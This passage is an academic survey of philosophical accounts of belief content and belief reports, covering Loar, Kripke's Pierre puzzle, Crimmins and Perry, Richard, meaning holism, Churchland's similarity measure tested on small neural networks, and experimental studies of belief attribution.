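If Burge is right, the causal version of the inferential-role account can't identify the man's belief by inner transitions alone, because those transitions are the same in both communities. Brandom's version has less trouble, because someone who uses the word "arthritis" takes on commitments he doesn't choose, and in the first community these include the claim that his ailment is in a joint. On Stich's account, the two beliefs differ in reference similarity, which matters more in some conversations than in others.

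### Loar's two kinds of content

Brian Loar accepted Burge's judgements about the reports but denied that they show how the patient's mind works. Segal, in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, reads Burge as arguing that the *cognitive* content of a person's concepts depends partly on the community, a conclusion Loar rejected. In *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988), Loar argued that the words after "that" follow social usage, but that we explain why someone thinks or acts as he does by a different, internal content, which depends on how his thoughts interact with one another and with what he perceives.

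Loar argued that beliefs reported with the same content sentence can explain behavior differently, and that beliefs reported with different content sentences can explain it in the same way. In Burge's example, the content sentences differ between the two communities, but the man goes to the doctor for the same reason in both. Loar also imagined that we find a diary whose author didn't swim because the water was too rough, and that we don't know whether it comes from Earth or Twin Earth. We would understand why the author stayed on the beach, even though we couldn't say whether the belief was about water or XYZ.

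Conversely, one content sentence can cover two psychologically different beliefs. Paul's French nanny taught him to call the cats around the house "chats". Later he learned about cats under their English name, without realising that chats are cats. He believes that all chats have tails and that all cats have tails. We would have to report either belief by saying that Paul believes that all cats have tails. But if he found a chat without a tail, he would give up the first belief and keep the second.

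Paul's case shows that a content sentence can leave out something we need to predict what a person will do, but not that internal content can explain everything we want to explain. If we ask why Burge's patient came home with something that helped his wrists, it matters that he and the doctor had both been thinking about arthritis. Internal content is also hard to state, because any sentence we use belongs to a language with its own social usage. The reader of the diary seems to understand it by imagining writing such a thing herself, which is close to what Quine thought we do whenever we report a belief.

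### Pierre and London

Loar's Paul is a variant of Kripke's Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. Pierre hears about a distant city called "Londres" and concludes that it is pretty. Later he moves to a dreary part of London, where he learns English from the people around him without translating it into French. He calls the city "London" and thinks it is ugly. He never realises that it is the city he heard about in France, and he still says "Londres est jolie" about the city he heard of there.

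Kripke's principles of disquotation and translation now lead to a problem in a few steps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar steps.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie" | the story |
| 2 | "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true | step 1 and disquotation in French |
| 3 | Pierre believes that London is pretty | step 2 and translation |
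| 4 | Pierre assents to "London is not pretty" | the story |
| 5 | Pierre believes that London is not pretty | step 4 and disquotation in English |
| 6 | Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty" | the story |
| 7 | Pierre does not believe that London is pretty | step 6 and the stronger principle |

As in Lois Lane's case, steps 3 and 5 attribute contradictory beliefs to someone who has reasoned perfectly well, and steps 3 and 7 make the attributor contradict herself.

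This argument, though, never swaps one name for another with the same bearer, so the contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption about what names contribute. Giving up the translation principle wouldn't remove the contradiction either, since Peter's two ideas of Paderewski produce it entirely in English.

A follower of Frege could point out that Pierre associates different descriptions with "Londres" and "London". But Kripke notes that people can be confused about two names even when they associate the same description with both. Someone may know Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann only as leading theoretical physicists and still wonder whether the names refer to one person or two.

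Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, concludes that Pierre's case refutes a simple analysis of belief sentences. He thinks the analysis already faced a problem, because it requires believers to know the essences of things, such as what makes a city London and no other, which they do not. If Lewis is right, we can describe Pierre's outlook without contradiction (he thinks that there is a pretty city called "Londres" and that he lives in an ugly one called "London"), and the difficulty is in what we attribute to him when we say "Pierre believes that London is pretty".

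### Referring to an idea

Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, also think there is nothing puzzling about Pierre until we report his beliefs. For them, a belief is a particular thing in someone's head that starts and stops, like a headache. It contains notions, their term for the person's ideas of individual things. Pierre has two notions of London, one formed from the stories and one formed by living there. Both are notions of London because London played the right part in their origins, but they lead him to say and do different things.

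Crimmins and Perry suggest that a belief report tacitly refers to one of the subject's notions. Speakers often refer to things without using a word for them. Someone who says "It's raining" is talking about a place, and hearers usually know which. The choice of words can help them work it out. If a caller in Palo Alto tells a friend in London that it is 11 a.m., he will take her to mean the time in Palo Alto, but if she says it is 8 p.m., he will take her to mean the time in London. Similarly, changing "Superman" to "Clark Kent" in a report of Lois's beliefs doesn't change who the reported belief is about, but it usually changes which of her notions the speaker has in mind.

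For a report that refers to one notion, and ignoring the time of the belief, their proposal is that the report is true if

∃*b* [B(*a*, *b*) ∧ Content(*b*) = *p* ∧ Responsible(*n*, *r*, *b*)].

For Crimmins and Perry, a belief report is true if and only if its subject has a belief with the content *p*, and the notion *n* is responsible for the object that fills the role *r* in that content. In Pierre's case, *p* is that London is pretty, and *r* is the role of the thing that is pretty. The report is true if *n* is the notion he formed from the stories, and false if *n* is the notion he formed by living in London. Because the same sentence can make a true report in one conversation and a false one in another, they reject both of Kripke's principles as general rules.

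A speaker does not always have a particular notion in mind. In Mark Twain's novel, the nobleman Miles Hendon meets Prince Edward in rags and takes him for a mad pauper. A reader who says that Miles believes that Edward Tudor is of royal blood assumes only that Miles has a normal notion of the prince, as every adult in England would. Crimmins and Perry allow such reports to specify a condition on notions instead of referring to one. The speaker can also be mistaken about the notion. Someone who sees a man facing a distant building and doesn't realise that he is blind may say, "He believes that that building is far away." He has no visual notion for her to refer to, so Crimmins and Perry think she has strictly made no claim, though it would be natural and true to reply that he doesn't believe that.

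### Translating a representation

Mark Richard's 1990 account does not use tacit reference. On his view, the content sentence must translate one of the subject's representations. Each part of the translation must refer to the same thing as the part it translates, and the context can add further restrictions. Crimmins (1992) illustrates these restrictions in *Context in the Attitudes* with Tom, who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same Roman. If the context allows the speaker's "Cicero" to translate only the representation that Tom connects with that name, then "Tom believes that Cicero is famous" may be true while "Tom believes that Tully is famous" is false. Similarly, "London" must translate Pierre's "Londres" when the conversation is about the stories, and his "London" when it is about his home.

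Richard's account is closer to the resemblance account. A sentence translates a thought by matching it, and the context determines what counts as a match, although Richard's restrictions are strict rules rather than degrees of similarity. Crimmins and Perry's account relies more on role, because speakers usually identify a notion by what caused it and what it leads the subject to do. For example, we can tell which of Miles's notions matters because it explains why he doesn't bow.

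Both accounts also require the content sentence to refer to whatever the subject's belief is about. Crimmins supports this with a test. We can say, "Tom believes that Tully denounced Catiline, but I don't mean that he would put it that way." We can't end the sentence instead with "but I don't mean that his belief is about Tully." The test suggests that, at least when the name has a bearer, reference is a stricter requirement than Stich allowed. But *The Prince and the Phone Booth* admits that an adult can truly say, "Timmy believes that the Tooth Fairy will make him rich," while knowing that there is no Tooth Fairy to refer to.

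Richard's restrictions also cause difficulties. Suppose John passes himself off to Cyril as his own father, and someone says, "He's falling for it; Cyril believes that John is John's father." This sounds true, but Richard's restrictions apply to names, so both uses of "John" have to translate the same representation. The report is then false unless Cyril thinks that a man can be his own father. Crimmins and Perry can link the first "John" to the man Cyril sees and the second to Cyril's older idea of John.

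The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another problem, in which it is the speaker who is confused. Lois points to a picture of the criminal Lex Luthor and says what Superman believes about him, and then what Clark Kent believes. She assumes that Superman has met Luthor and that Clark has only read about him, so she intends "he" to translate one kind of idea in her reports about Superman and another in her reports about Clark. Since Superman and Clark are one man, no translation can satisfy both restrictions. Richard's theory then makes all her reports false, even "Superman believes that he is identical with himself". Richard later proposed that such a report is true if it is true under every way of resolving the conflict, but Michael Nelson argued that this still counts some true reports as false.

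Crimmins and Perry have trouble with a different kind of case, which Richard invented in 1983. A man is talking to a woman on the phone. Through his window he sees a woman in a phone booth and a runaway steamroller heading towards it. He doesn't realise that she is the woman he is talking to. He waves at her but says nothing into the phone. If he said into the phone, "I believe you are in danger," it would seem false. The woman sees someone waving and says over the phone, "The man watching me believes that I'm in danger." He can truly reply, "The man watching you believes you are in danger."

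The man's two reports have the same speaker, believer and content sentence. Crimmins and Perry explain the difference between them by a rule about "I". Someone who says "I believe that you are in danger" refers to the notion connected with his own use of "you", which here is the man's notion of the woman on the phone. When the man says "the man watching you" instead, he directs attention to the notion that makes him wave. But this rule is too narrow, because according to the encyclopedia we can construct similar cases without the word "I", as long as the speaker doesn't realise that two of the people she is discussing are the same.

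A more general worry is that if a sentence's content can include an object that none of its words stands for, it is unclear what limits there are on that content. With enough context, someone could use "2 + 2 = 4" to let a friend know that she is going to the shop, but that isn't part of the sentence's content. Crimmins and Perry need some way to distinguish the content of a report from what a hearer can work out from it. Their comparison with "It's raining" helps, since rain always falls somewhere, but it is less obvious that believing always involves a notion.

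In *How we ascribe beliefs to others*, Jones (2008) rejects the assumption, shared by both repairs, that a true report picks out a single inner state. He treats a report as an answer to a question from someone with particular interests and background knowledge, and holds that its truth depends on what the subject is disposed and able to do, say, think and feel. Someone who asks whether Pierre would enjoy a trip to the city in the stories should be told that he believes it is pretty, while someone who asks whether he likes the view from his window should be told that he doesn't. This account avoids the problem of referring to things hidden in Pierre's head, but Pierre's two sets of dispositions still need explaining, and the obvious explanation is that he has two ideas of one city.

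### Two factors or one long role?

An inferential-role theorist who accepts these arguments has two main options. One is to treat a belief as having two factors, an internal role that explains what the believer thinks and does, and a relation to the world that determines when the belief is true. Perry drew a similar distinction in his earlier work. If two people each think "I am hungry", they are in the same state but believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. If one of them instead points at the other and thinks "He is hungry", while the other still thinks "I am hungry", they believe the same thing but are in different states. On the two-factor view, Oscar and his double share the internal role but differ in their relation to the world. Pierre's two notions have different internal roles but are about the same city.

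It is hard to say what keeps the factors together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked why there couldn't be a state with the inferential role of the belief that 4 is prime and the truth conditions of the belief that water is wet. If the factors are independent, nothing seems to prevent such a state, yet it makes no sense as a belief. Crimmins and Perry's account suggests an answer, since they say that a belief guides reasoning and action in ways that tend to get the believer what she wants if its content is true. Ben's belief leads him to go to the bakery, and whether going there helps him depends on whether the bakery is open, not on whether 4 is prime. This would restrict which roles can go with which truth conditions, but then the factors would no longer be separate.

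The other option, which Harman proposed, is a single role that includes things outside the head. On this view, the role of Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass begins with the water he sees and ends with the water he drinks. His double's role begins and ends with XYZ, so the two beliefs have different roles, and Twin Earth is no longer a counterexample. We can treat Burge's patient the same way by including the doctors and dictionaries he defers to. But Oscar and his double both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and we would like to explain both actions in the same way. To do that, we have to ignore the two ends of the role and consider only the middle, which the two-factor theorist called the internal role.

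The options differ more clearly over Timmy's belief in the Tooth Fairy. A two-factor theorist can say that his belief has an ordinary internal role, which explains why he puts his tooth under the pillow, but no relation to an object. If a belief's role has to extend to the thing it is about, Timmy's cannot, because the Tooth Fairy does not exist. The defender of a single role can trace it back to the parents who told him the story, but his belief is not about them.

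## Can two people share a belief if their inferences differ?

However far a belief's role extends into the world, it includes the inferences that the believer draws, and these differ from person to person. Suppose that on a Tuesday Ana and Ben both say that the bakery is open. Ana used to work there, so she concludes that the ovens have been hot since four in the morning. Ben concludes only that he can buy a loaf. We would normally say that they believe the same thing and that Ana knows more about bakeries. But if inferential role settles content, it isn't obvious that we can, because of the following argument:

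1. The content of a belief depends on at least some of the inferences its owner draws with it.
2. If some of those inferences count, they all do.
3. So the content of a belief depends on all the inferences its owner draws with it.
4. No two people draw all the same inferences.
5. So no two people have beliefs with the same content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the first three steps as the usual argument for holism and explains how a small difference spreads. Someone's use of "squirrel" is connected to her use of "animal", which is connected to "koala", which is connected to "Australia". If she changes her mind about Australia, her word "squirrel" has slightly different connections and therefore, by step 3, a different meaning.

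If the conclusion is true, much of what we ordinarily say about beliefs is false. Ben can't change his mind about whether the bakery is open, because coming to think it is shut changes what he means by "bakery", so what he now denies is not what he used to believe. Ana can't disagree with him about it, for the same reason. She can't tell him anything new either, because he would understand her words as she does only if he already shared all her beliefs. Psychologists couldn't say that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them tend to drink it, because no two people would have that belief. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore drew most of these consequences in a 1992 book and concluded that holism is intolerable.

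The move from step 3 to step 5 requires "depends on" to mean that every change in the inferences changes the content. But it could mean only that every inference helps to settle the content. Every vote helps to settle who wins an election, but a single vote hardly ever changes the winner. Similarly, all of Ana's and Ben's inferences might help to settle what they mean by "bakery", and the two could still mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point, saying that a holist has to show that different patterns of use always produce different meanings. Someone who holds that the content *is* the role can't use this reply to the argument, because on her view a different role is a different content.

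Block (1998), in *Holism*, lists three replies that holists have given. Some speak of degrees of similarity in meaning, some divide content into two factors, and some accept that there is no real difference between changing one's meanings and changing one's beliefs. People who want to avoid holism usually reject step 2.

### Choosing which inferences count

Someone who rejects step 2 holds that content depends on only a few privileged inferences, as the meaning of "kill" might depend on its links to "cause" and "die". One obstacle is Quine's doubt that meaning can be separated from general knowledge. Another is Williamson's experts, who refuse even the inference from "vixen" to "female fox". In a harder case, Ana and Ben each point at the water and say, "That is a whale," but Ana thinks that whales are mammals and Ben thinks that they are fish. If the inference to "It is a mammal" is privileged,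 Ben has never had a belief about whales. If it isn't, we need another privileged inference, and people can be wrong about most of the candidates too.

Fodor and Lepore object that we can't count only some inferences as part of what a belief is, because once some count there is no compelling reason to exclude the rest. This doesn't show that every inference counts. We can't say exactly how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have become more hopeful since Quine's day that someone can draw a workable line between the inferences that count and those that don't, though every proposal is controversial.

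For the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, the conversation determines which inferences two people must have in common to share a belief. People have very different beliefs about sugar, but if someone asks whether you would like some in your coffee, only a few of those beliefs matter, such as that it is sweet and white, and you probably both hold them. On the ferry, Ana and Ben can share a belief about the whale as long as they are only deciding whether to fetch a camera. But when they argue about whether whales are fish, the inference they disagree about becomes relevant, so they no longer share the content they were supposed to be arguing about. Bilgrami can stipulate that the shared content includes only what both of them accept, which excludes Ben's belief that whales are fish. But if Ben then looks for whales among the fish in a field guide, only that belief can explain why.

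### Counting the inferences two people share

The other solution is to require only that the two beliefs have similar content, rather than the same content. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) name Harman, Block and Stich as supporters of this idea, although Harman and Block defend inferential-role theories and Stich is our main example of a resemblance theorist. The simplest way to measure similarity is to count inferences. Suppose Ana and Ben each draw four conclusions from "That is a whale".

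| Conclusion | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| It lives in the sea | yes | yes |
| It is an animal | yes | yes |
| It is a mammal | yes | no |
| It breathes air | yes | no |
| It is a fish | no | yes |
| It lays eggs | no | yes |

They share two conclusions out of six, so their beliefs overlap by a third. Now suppose that Ben watches the whale blow, concludes that it breathes air, and gives up the idea that it lays eggs. He and Ana then share three conclusions out of five. We can describe him as having learned something and moved closer to Ana's view, without claiming that they ever meant exactly the same thing by "whale". (Stich would also weight the conclusions to suit the conversation.)

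For some words, two people's beliefs will overlap very little. Someone who has never been to Omaha may know little more than that it is a city in the United States, while someone who grew up there has thousands of beliefs about its streets and schools. Yet both can believe that it is raining in Omaha. Even people who reject Bilgrami's idea as a complete theory can use it here, because the Omaha native and the outsider have much more in common if we compare only the beliefs that matter to a conversation about the weather.

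Similarity also fails to carry over from one pair of people to the next. Suppose Carl, who has met whales only in stories, concludes that the thing in the water is a fish, lays eggs, is good to eat and brings bad luck. He shares two conclusions out of six with Ben as Ben was at first, and so does Ana. But Carl and Ana share none out of eight. If an overlap of a third is enough to count as having the same belief, Ana has the same belief as Ben, and Ben has the same belief as Carl, but Ana and Carl have different beliefs. This is tolerable in everyday reports, where "the same" is often used loosely, but it is more serious for a theory of how the meaning of a sentence is built up from the meanings of its words. Fodor and Lepore point out that such a theory needs something that stays constant when a word enters a longer phrase, whereas what counts as similar can change from one comparison to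 the next. Cats resemble leopards because both are felines, and leopards resemble explosions because both are dangerous, but cats don't resemble explosions.

Fodor and Lepore mainly object to how we filled in the table. We entered "It lives in the sea" as a conclusion that Ana and Ben share. But Ana thinks of the sea as salt water, while Ben counts any stretch of water too wide to see across as sea. Ana also thinks that people are animals, and Ben doesn't. By the holist's own argument, their conclusions about the sea have different contents, and so do their conclusions about animals. We should therefore give each of these two conclusions separate rows for Ana and Ben. The table then has eight conclusions, and Ana and Ben share none. We could count two as shared only by assuming that "sea" and "animal" have the same content for both speakers, which is the kind of sameness that similarity was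 supposed to replace.

A two-factor theorist can reply that two conclusions are the same if they have the same truth conditions, whatever else each person would infer from them. If Ana's and Ben's words "sea" and "animal" refer to the same things, despite Ben's odd ideas, the overlap is again two in six. But the comparison now depends heavily on reference. Suppose that Lois and a colleague who knows Superman's secret both see a man in glasses go into the office. Lois concludes that Clark Kent is inside, and the colleague concludes that Superman is. These count as the same conclusion, although only the colleague now expects the man inside to be able to help with a falling aeroplane. To distinguish the two conclusions, the theorist has to appeal again to the inferential roles she was trying to compare.

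Fodor and Lepore also argue that even a workable measure of similarity would not help explain what people do. If a woman wants diamonds and believes she can get them only at a certain shop, she will normally go there. This explanation fails if she wants diamonds but her belief is about imitation diamonds, however closely they resemble real ones. Similarly, two landscapes may look very much alike even though one contains a tiger that can kill someone.

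These examples are less damaging than they seem. The woman's desire and belief are in one mind at one time, and holism allows both to involve the same concept of a diamond. The principle that people do what they think will get them what they want can therefore hold exactly of each person, even if no two people share a concept. The objection is stronger when it concerns generalisations about everyone who has a particular belief, such as the belief that there is a tiger nearby. On a similarity theory, that description covers a range of beliefs, and we have to hope that the differences among them don't affect whether people run.

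### Comparing patterns of distance

The philosopher Paul Churchland has tried to define similarity without first matching concepts one by one. He treats each representation as a point in a space with many dimensions. In a simple model of how people recognise faces, one dimension might be the width of the nose, and faces that look alike are close together. Fodor and Lepore asked in 1992 how we could tell whether two people have the same space. The two spaces would need the same dimensions, and to decide whether one of Ben's dimensions means the same as one of Ana's, we would again need the notion of sameness of meaning.

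Churchland replied in 1998 that what matters is a point's position relative to the other points, together with its causal ties to the world, and not the dimensions of the space. Suppose the distances from red to yellow, yellow to blue and red to blue are 1, 2.5 and 3 in Ana's space, and 2, 5 and 6 in Ben's. Each of Ben's distances is twice Ana's, so the pattern is the same, even if his space has ten dimensions and hers has three. We can see this without knowing what any dimension stands for.

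Churchland relied on *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998), which tested the idea on small artificial neural networks. Each network had an input layer, a hidden layer in the middle and an output layer. Laakso and Cottrell recorded the activity of the hidden units for each sample and measured the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of samples. With *m* samples there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 such distances, so their 627 colour samples gave 196,251. They then calculated the correlation between the distances in one network and those in another. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of distances match perfectly except for scale, and a correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation between them.

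They trained the networks to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They used four input encodings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three encoded measurements of the light from each sample, as decimal numbers, strings of binary digits, or bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list, but the list was in order of colour, with all the reds first, so the numbers carried some information about colour. In the first experiment, they trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting settings. In the second, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, and networks with only one or two failed to learn the task.

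| Networks compared | Correlation between hidden-layer distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different random starts (first experiment) | above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and bump encodings with one another (first experiment) | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, three to ten hidden units (second experiment) | 0.934 on average |
| Decimal encoding with list numbers (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

The third row is the best evidence for Churchland. Networks of different sizes arrived at nearly the same arrangement in their hidden layers, and they didn't simply copy their inputs. The distances in their hidden layers had an average correlation of only 0.232 with the distances among the decimal inputs, and 0.333 with those among the list numbers.

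The second row is less impressive. The decimal and bump inputs had a correlation of almost 1 before any training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the list numbers were a really different kind of input, and the agreement with them was much weaker. Laakso and Cottrell think the drop to 0.3 in the second experiment was probably due to shorter training. They may be right, but it means that two networks can learn to give the same five answers and still arrange the samples quite differently. If we used the measure to test for shared concepts, we would have to say that these networks share hardly any, even though they label the same samples red.

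Fodor and Lepore answer that Churchland has confused neural spaces with semantic spaces. Each dimension of a neural space represents how active one neuron is, whereas each dimension of a semantic space represents a property that someone might think a thing has. Laakso and Cottrell found similar patterns of activity in networks with different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore think this explains how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, much as we might explain how a wooden object and a plastic one can both be pawns. They think it doesn't explain how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts.

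They use the concept of a rock to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one person's space has only the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. A second person's space has the same three dimensions, and she places rocks on them exactly where the first person does. But her space also has a dimension for how alive things are, and she thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, yet we would hardly say the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

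This is a good objection to a passage where Churchland suggests comparing spaces by finding a smaller space inside a larger one. It works less well against the measure Laakso and Cottrell used, because they calculated distances in the whole space. In her whole space, rocks are further from pebble-shaped sweets than they are in his, but no further from anything she thinks is just as alive as a rock. The pattern of distances is different, so the correlation would go down, as it should.

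The objection that neural spaces differ from semantic spaces is harder to answer. The floors of a five-storey building and the days from Monday to Friday have the same pattern of distances, but thinking about Tuesday is not thinking about the second floor. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such mix-ups by labelling each point with the colour sample that produced it, so they know in advance which points in two networks come from the same sample. Their comparison therefore relies on shared causal links to the world as well as on internal relations. Fodor uses links of this kind to explain content. He and Lepore ask why, if a causal link can give a representation of red its content, it shouldn't do the same for a representation of a dog, regardless of that representation's position in a space.

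Researchers now use more elaborate versions of the method to compare brains with one another and with computer models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that one popular version, representational similarity analysis, can lead researchers to mistaken conclusions about the mechanisms behind the patterns. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* objects that there are too many competing measures and no settled account of what makes two neural systems alike.

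Even a perfect measure of this kind would not be enough to establish whether two people share a belief. The colour networks sort samples, but they draw no conclusions from "That is red". The measure also gives a single number for all 627 samples, whereas we want to know whether Ana and Ben share one particular belief about a whale. Two people could agree closely about animals overall and still differ completely about whales.

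### Moving between perspectives

Brandom accepts more of the argument from holism than most people do. Whiting writes in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* that Brandom takes all of a claim's inferential relations to help determine its content, and that he acknowledges this seems to threaten mutual understanding. Wanderer, in *Communication*, thinks the problem is especially serious for Brandom because he openly endorses the features of his theory that lead to it and avoids most of the usual solutions.

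Brandom denies that people need to share a content to communicate. They talk because they have different information, so he doesn't want a theory that explains the differences away. In *Löst Brandoms Inferentialismus bedeutungsholistische Kommunikationsprobleme?*, Mueller describes Brandom's model as "navigating among perspectives without sharing content" and asks whether it solves the communication problems that meaning holism raises.

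Suppose Ben calls out, "The fish has gone under the boat!" Ana doesn't think there is a fish, but she takes him to be talking about the whale, and she tells the captain, "Ben believes of the whale that it has gone under the boat." She concludes that it will soon come up to breathe, and the captain stops the engine. Ben still thinks whales stay under water as long as they like, so he wouldn't conclude this. Ana can work out what follows from his remark given his beliefs, which she needs to predict him, and what follows given her own, which she needs to protect the whale. She has learned something from Ben even though they have different concepts of a whale.

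Ana and Ben may seem to share at least the whale, since she can use what he says only if his words "the fish" are about the same animal as her words "the whale". Brandom would say that when Ana treats them as about the same animal, she takes on a commitment of her own rather than recognizing a fact independent of every scorekeeper. She could be wrong. If Ben was watching a large shark on the other side of the ferry, Ana will wait in vain for a whale to come up where she expects it, and she will have to correct her score. This is a plausible account of how people discover that they have misunderstood one another. But a critic can ask the same question about "under" and "boat", since Ben has his own perspective on those too, and Ana can't interpret every word of his by taking others for granted. In practice she does take most of them for granted, and this usually works, but the critic will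 say that it works because she and Ben mean the same by them.

Brandom can also restore some common ground by counting the inferences people ought to draw. By calling the animal a whale, Ben commits himself to its breathing air, just as Ana does, so they can share the same content even though Ben is mistaken about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can't include every inference that happens to lead from truth to truth. As long as gold costs less than platinum, it is correct to infer from "This is gold" that it is worth less per ounce than platinum. If the price of gold rises enough, that inference becomes incorrect, but "Susan loves gold" keeps its meaning. Brandom would need some way of privileging other inferences over ones like this, or he would have to accept that meanings are only roughly stable.

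### How much each account needs the other

Inferential-role theorists may have to appeal to resemblance, depending on how they respond to the argument from holism. Someone who identifies the content of a belief with its whole role has to admit that Ben never has a belief with exactly the content that Ana would express by saying "That is a whale". If Ana's report that Ben believes that it is a whale is still true, its truth must require something less than sameness of content. The obvious candidate is similarity of role, which is very close to what Stich calls causal-pattern similarity. A theorist who takes only some inferences to fix content, or who holds that reference determines when beliefs are true, can instead say that Ana and Ben believe exactly the same thing about the whale but draw different inferences from it.

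Fodor and Lepore's objection to the table also applies to resemblance theories such as Stich's, because we have to match Ben's other states with Ana's to judge either causal-pattern or ideological similarity. Laakso and Cottrell's method suggests a way to avoid this circularity, because it links each point to something external and then compares all the points at once. But Stich would then have to begin with reference, which he ranks below causal patterns and is willing to ignore in some conversations. These links also exist only for some concepts. We can show two people the same colour sample or the same whale and see how each of them responds, but we can't show them anything that would reveal what they mean by "unless".

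## Which account fits the way people attribute beliefs?

As evidence that reference usually matters, Stich reported that most of the people he asked thought Tom and Dick have different beliefs about their two politicians called "Ike". In 1994, Hewson tested this on 15 psychology undergraduates and 135 people who had replied by email to a call for volunteers.

### Tom, Dick and the twins

Some participants read Stich's own story and said whether Tom and Dick have the same or different beliefs when they say that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf. Hewson suspected that Stich's wording encouraged the answer "different", because it stresses how little the two politicians had in common. Other participants therefore read a version that stresses what the politicians shared.

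Everyone also read a story about identical twins. Sam usually wears a suit and Jim wears jeans. Sara sees a man in a suit walk past her window and thinks, "There goes Sam," but it is Jim, dressed for a job interview. Meanwhile, Sam walks past Jane's window, and she has the same thought. In one version, both women know Sam well. In the other, Jane has never heard of Sam and uses the name "Sam" for Jim, whom she knows.

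Some participants simply answered whether the beliefs were the same. The others imagined they were scientists who predict behaviour from beliefs, and answered for that purpose.

| Story | Question | Same | Different | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ike, Stich's version | plain | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Ike, Stich's version | prediction | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Ike, similarities stressed | plain | 41% | 22% | 37% |
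| Ike, similarities stressed | prediction | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | plain | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Twins, both women know Sam | prediction | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Twins, one woman knows only Jim | plain | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Twins, one woman knows only Jim | prediction | 34% | 32% | 34% |

"Different" was never the most common answer. In three of the eight conditions, "same" led by a statistically significant margin. Hewson concludes that everyday judgements favour the kind of narrow causal account that Stich rejected.

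Two of those three conditions are poor evidence for this, because they use the story in which both women know Sam. Sara sees Jim and mistakenly believes that Sam is walking past. Jane believes the same thing about Sam, correctly. Stich could therefore also expect people to answer "same". Hewson counts the beliefs as having different referents only because she defines a belief's referent as whatever immediately caused it. When one woman instead used the name "Sam" for Jim, far fewer people said the beliefs were the same. This was the only one of Hewson's three changes that had a significant effect, and it seems to count against her conclusion, since a narrow account is supposed to ignore the believer's history.

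The Ike results are more awkward for Stich. People who read his own version were almost evenly divided, and those who answered "different" often had reasons unrelated to reference. Many said Tom and Dick came from such different cultures that they must have different ideas about golf. A substantial number of participants said they couldn't answer without knowing more about each person's other beliefs. Both reasons concern what Stich calls ideological similarity, so the people he asked may not have been responding to reference either.

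Stich's appeal to context can explain much of this. If sameness of belief is a matter of similarity for some purpose, a question that gives no purpose should produce divided and unclear answers. He could add that Hewson asked whether two beliefs were the same, not whether a particular belief report was true. It is harder for him to explain why telling participants to think about prediction made so little difference. This should have made them care more about causal patterns and less about reference, as we do when we explain why Peter threw the wrong lever. But "same" answers rose in only one of the four stories, and Hewson found no significant effect overall. With fewer than forty people in an average condition, she could easily have missed a moderate effect, and imagining that one is a scientist may be too weak a change of context. Still, if Stich can appeal to context both when people's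 answers change and when they don't, he needs to say in advance which contexts should matter.

### Knowing something without believing it

Other experiments test how much of a belief's usual role a state must have before people call it a belief. They arose from a dispute about whether knowing something requires believing it. Most philosophers think it does, but Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) argue in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* that some people know things without believing them, or while on the vague border between believing and not believing them.

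In one case from *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri 2015), Kate has revised hard for a history exam and has often recited the year in which Queen Elizabeth died. When she reaches that question she panics, can't remember, and guesses "1603", which is correct. In one group of participants, 87 per cent said she knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, but only 37 per cent of another group said she believed it. In a second case, a well-meaning professor has an unconscious bias against certain students. Here 63 per cent agreed that she knew these students were as capable as the others, and 23 per cent agreed that she believed it.

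David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that Kate still has the belief but panic keeps her from using it. They asked participants whether she still believed the date in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it. About 60 per cent now said that she both knew and believed it. This is weaker support than it seems, because Rose and Schaffer had told participants what to count as believing.

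Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, looked for cases in which nothing stops the subject from using the information. One is Cassie, a border collie that barks four times when asked what 2 + 2 is. Another is Karen, whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still holds that the earth does not go round the sun, but on her physics exam she answers "true" to the statement that it does. Of their participants, 28 per cent said that Cassie knows but does not believe that 2 + 2 = 4, and 46 per cent said that Karen knows but does not believe that the earth goes round the sun.

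Murray and colleagues propose that belief requires mental assent but knowledge does not. This fits the case of Karen, who gives the examiners the answer they want without accepting it. Assent is less convincing as a general requirement for belief, because people readily say that Fido believes the squirrel is in the tree, even though Fido doesn't seem to assent to anything.

### Thin and thick belief

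Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that people use "belief" in two senses. Someone has a *thin* belief that *p* if she represents *p* as true and stores it as information. A *thick* belief also requires something more, such as being glad that *p*, openly endorsing it, or acting on it. Their example is Michael, a politician who can explain exactly why a bill to help the poor matters but does nothing to support it on the day of the vote. He seems to have the thin belief that the bill is important but not the thick one.

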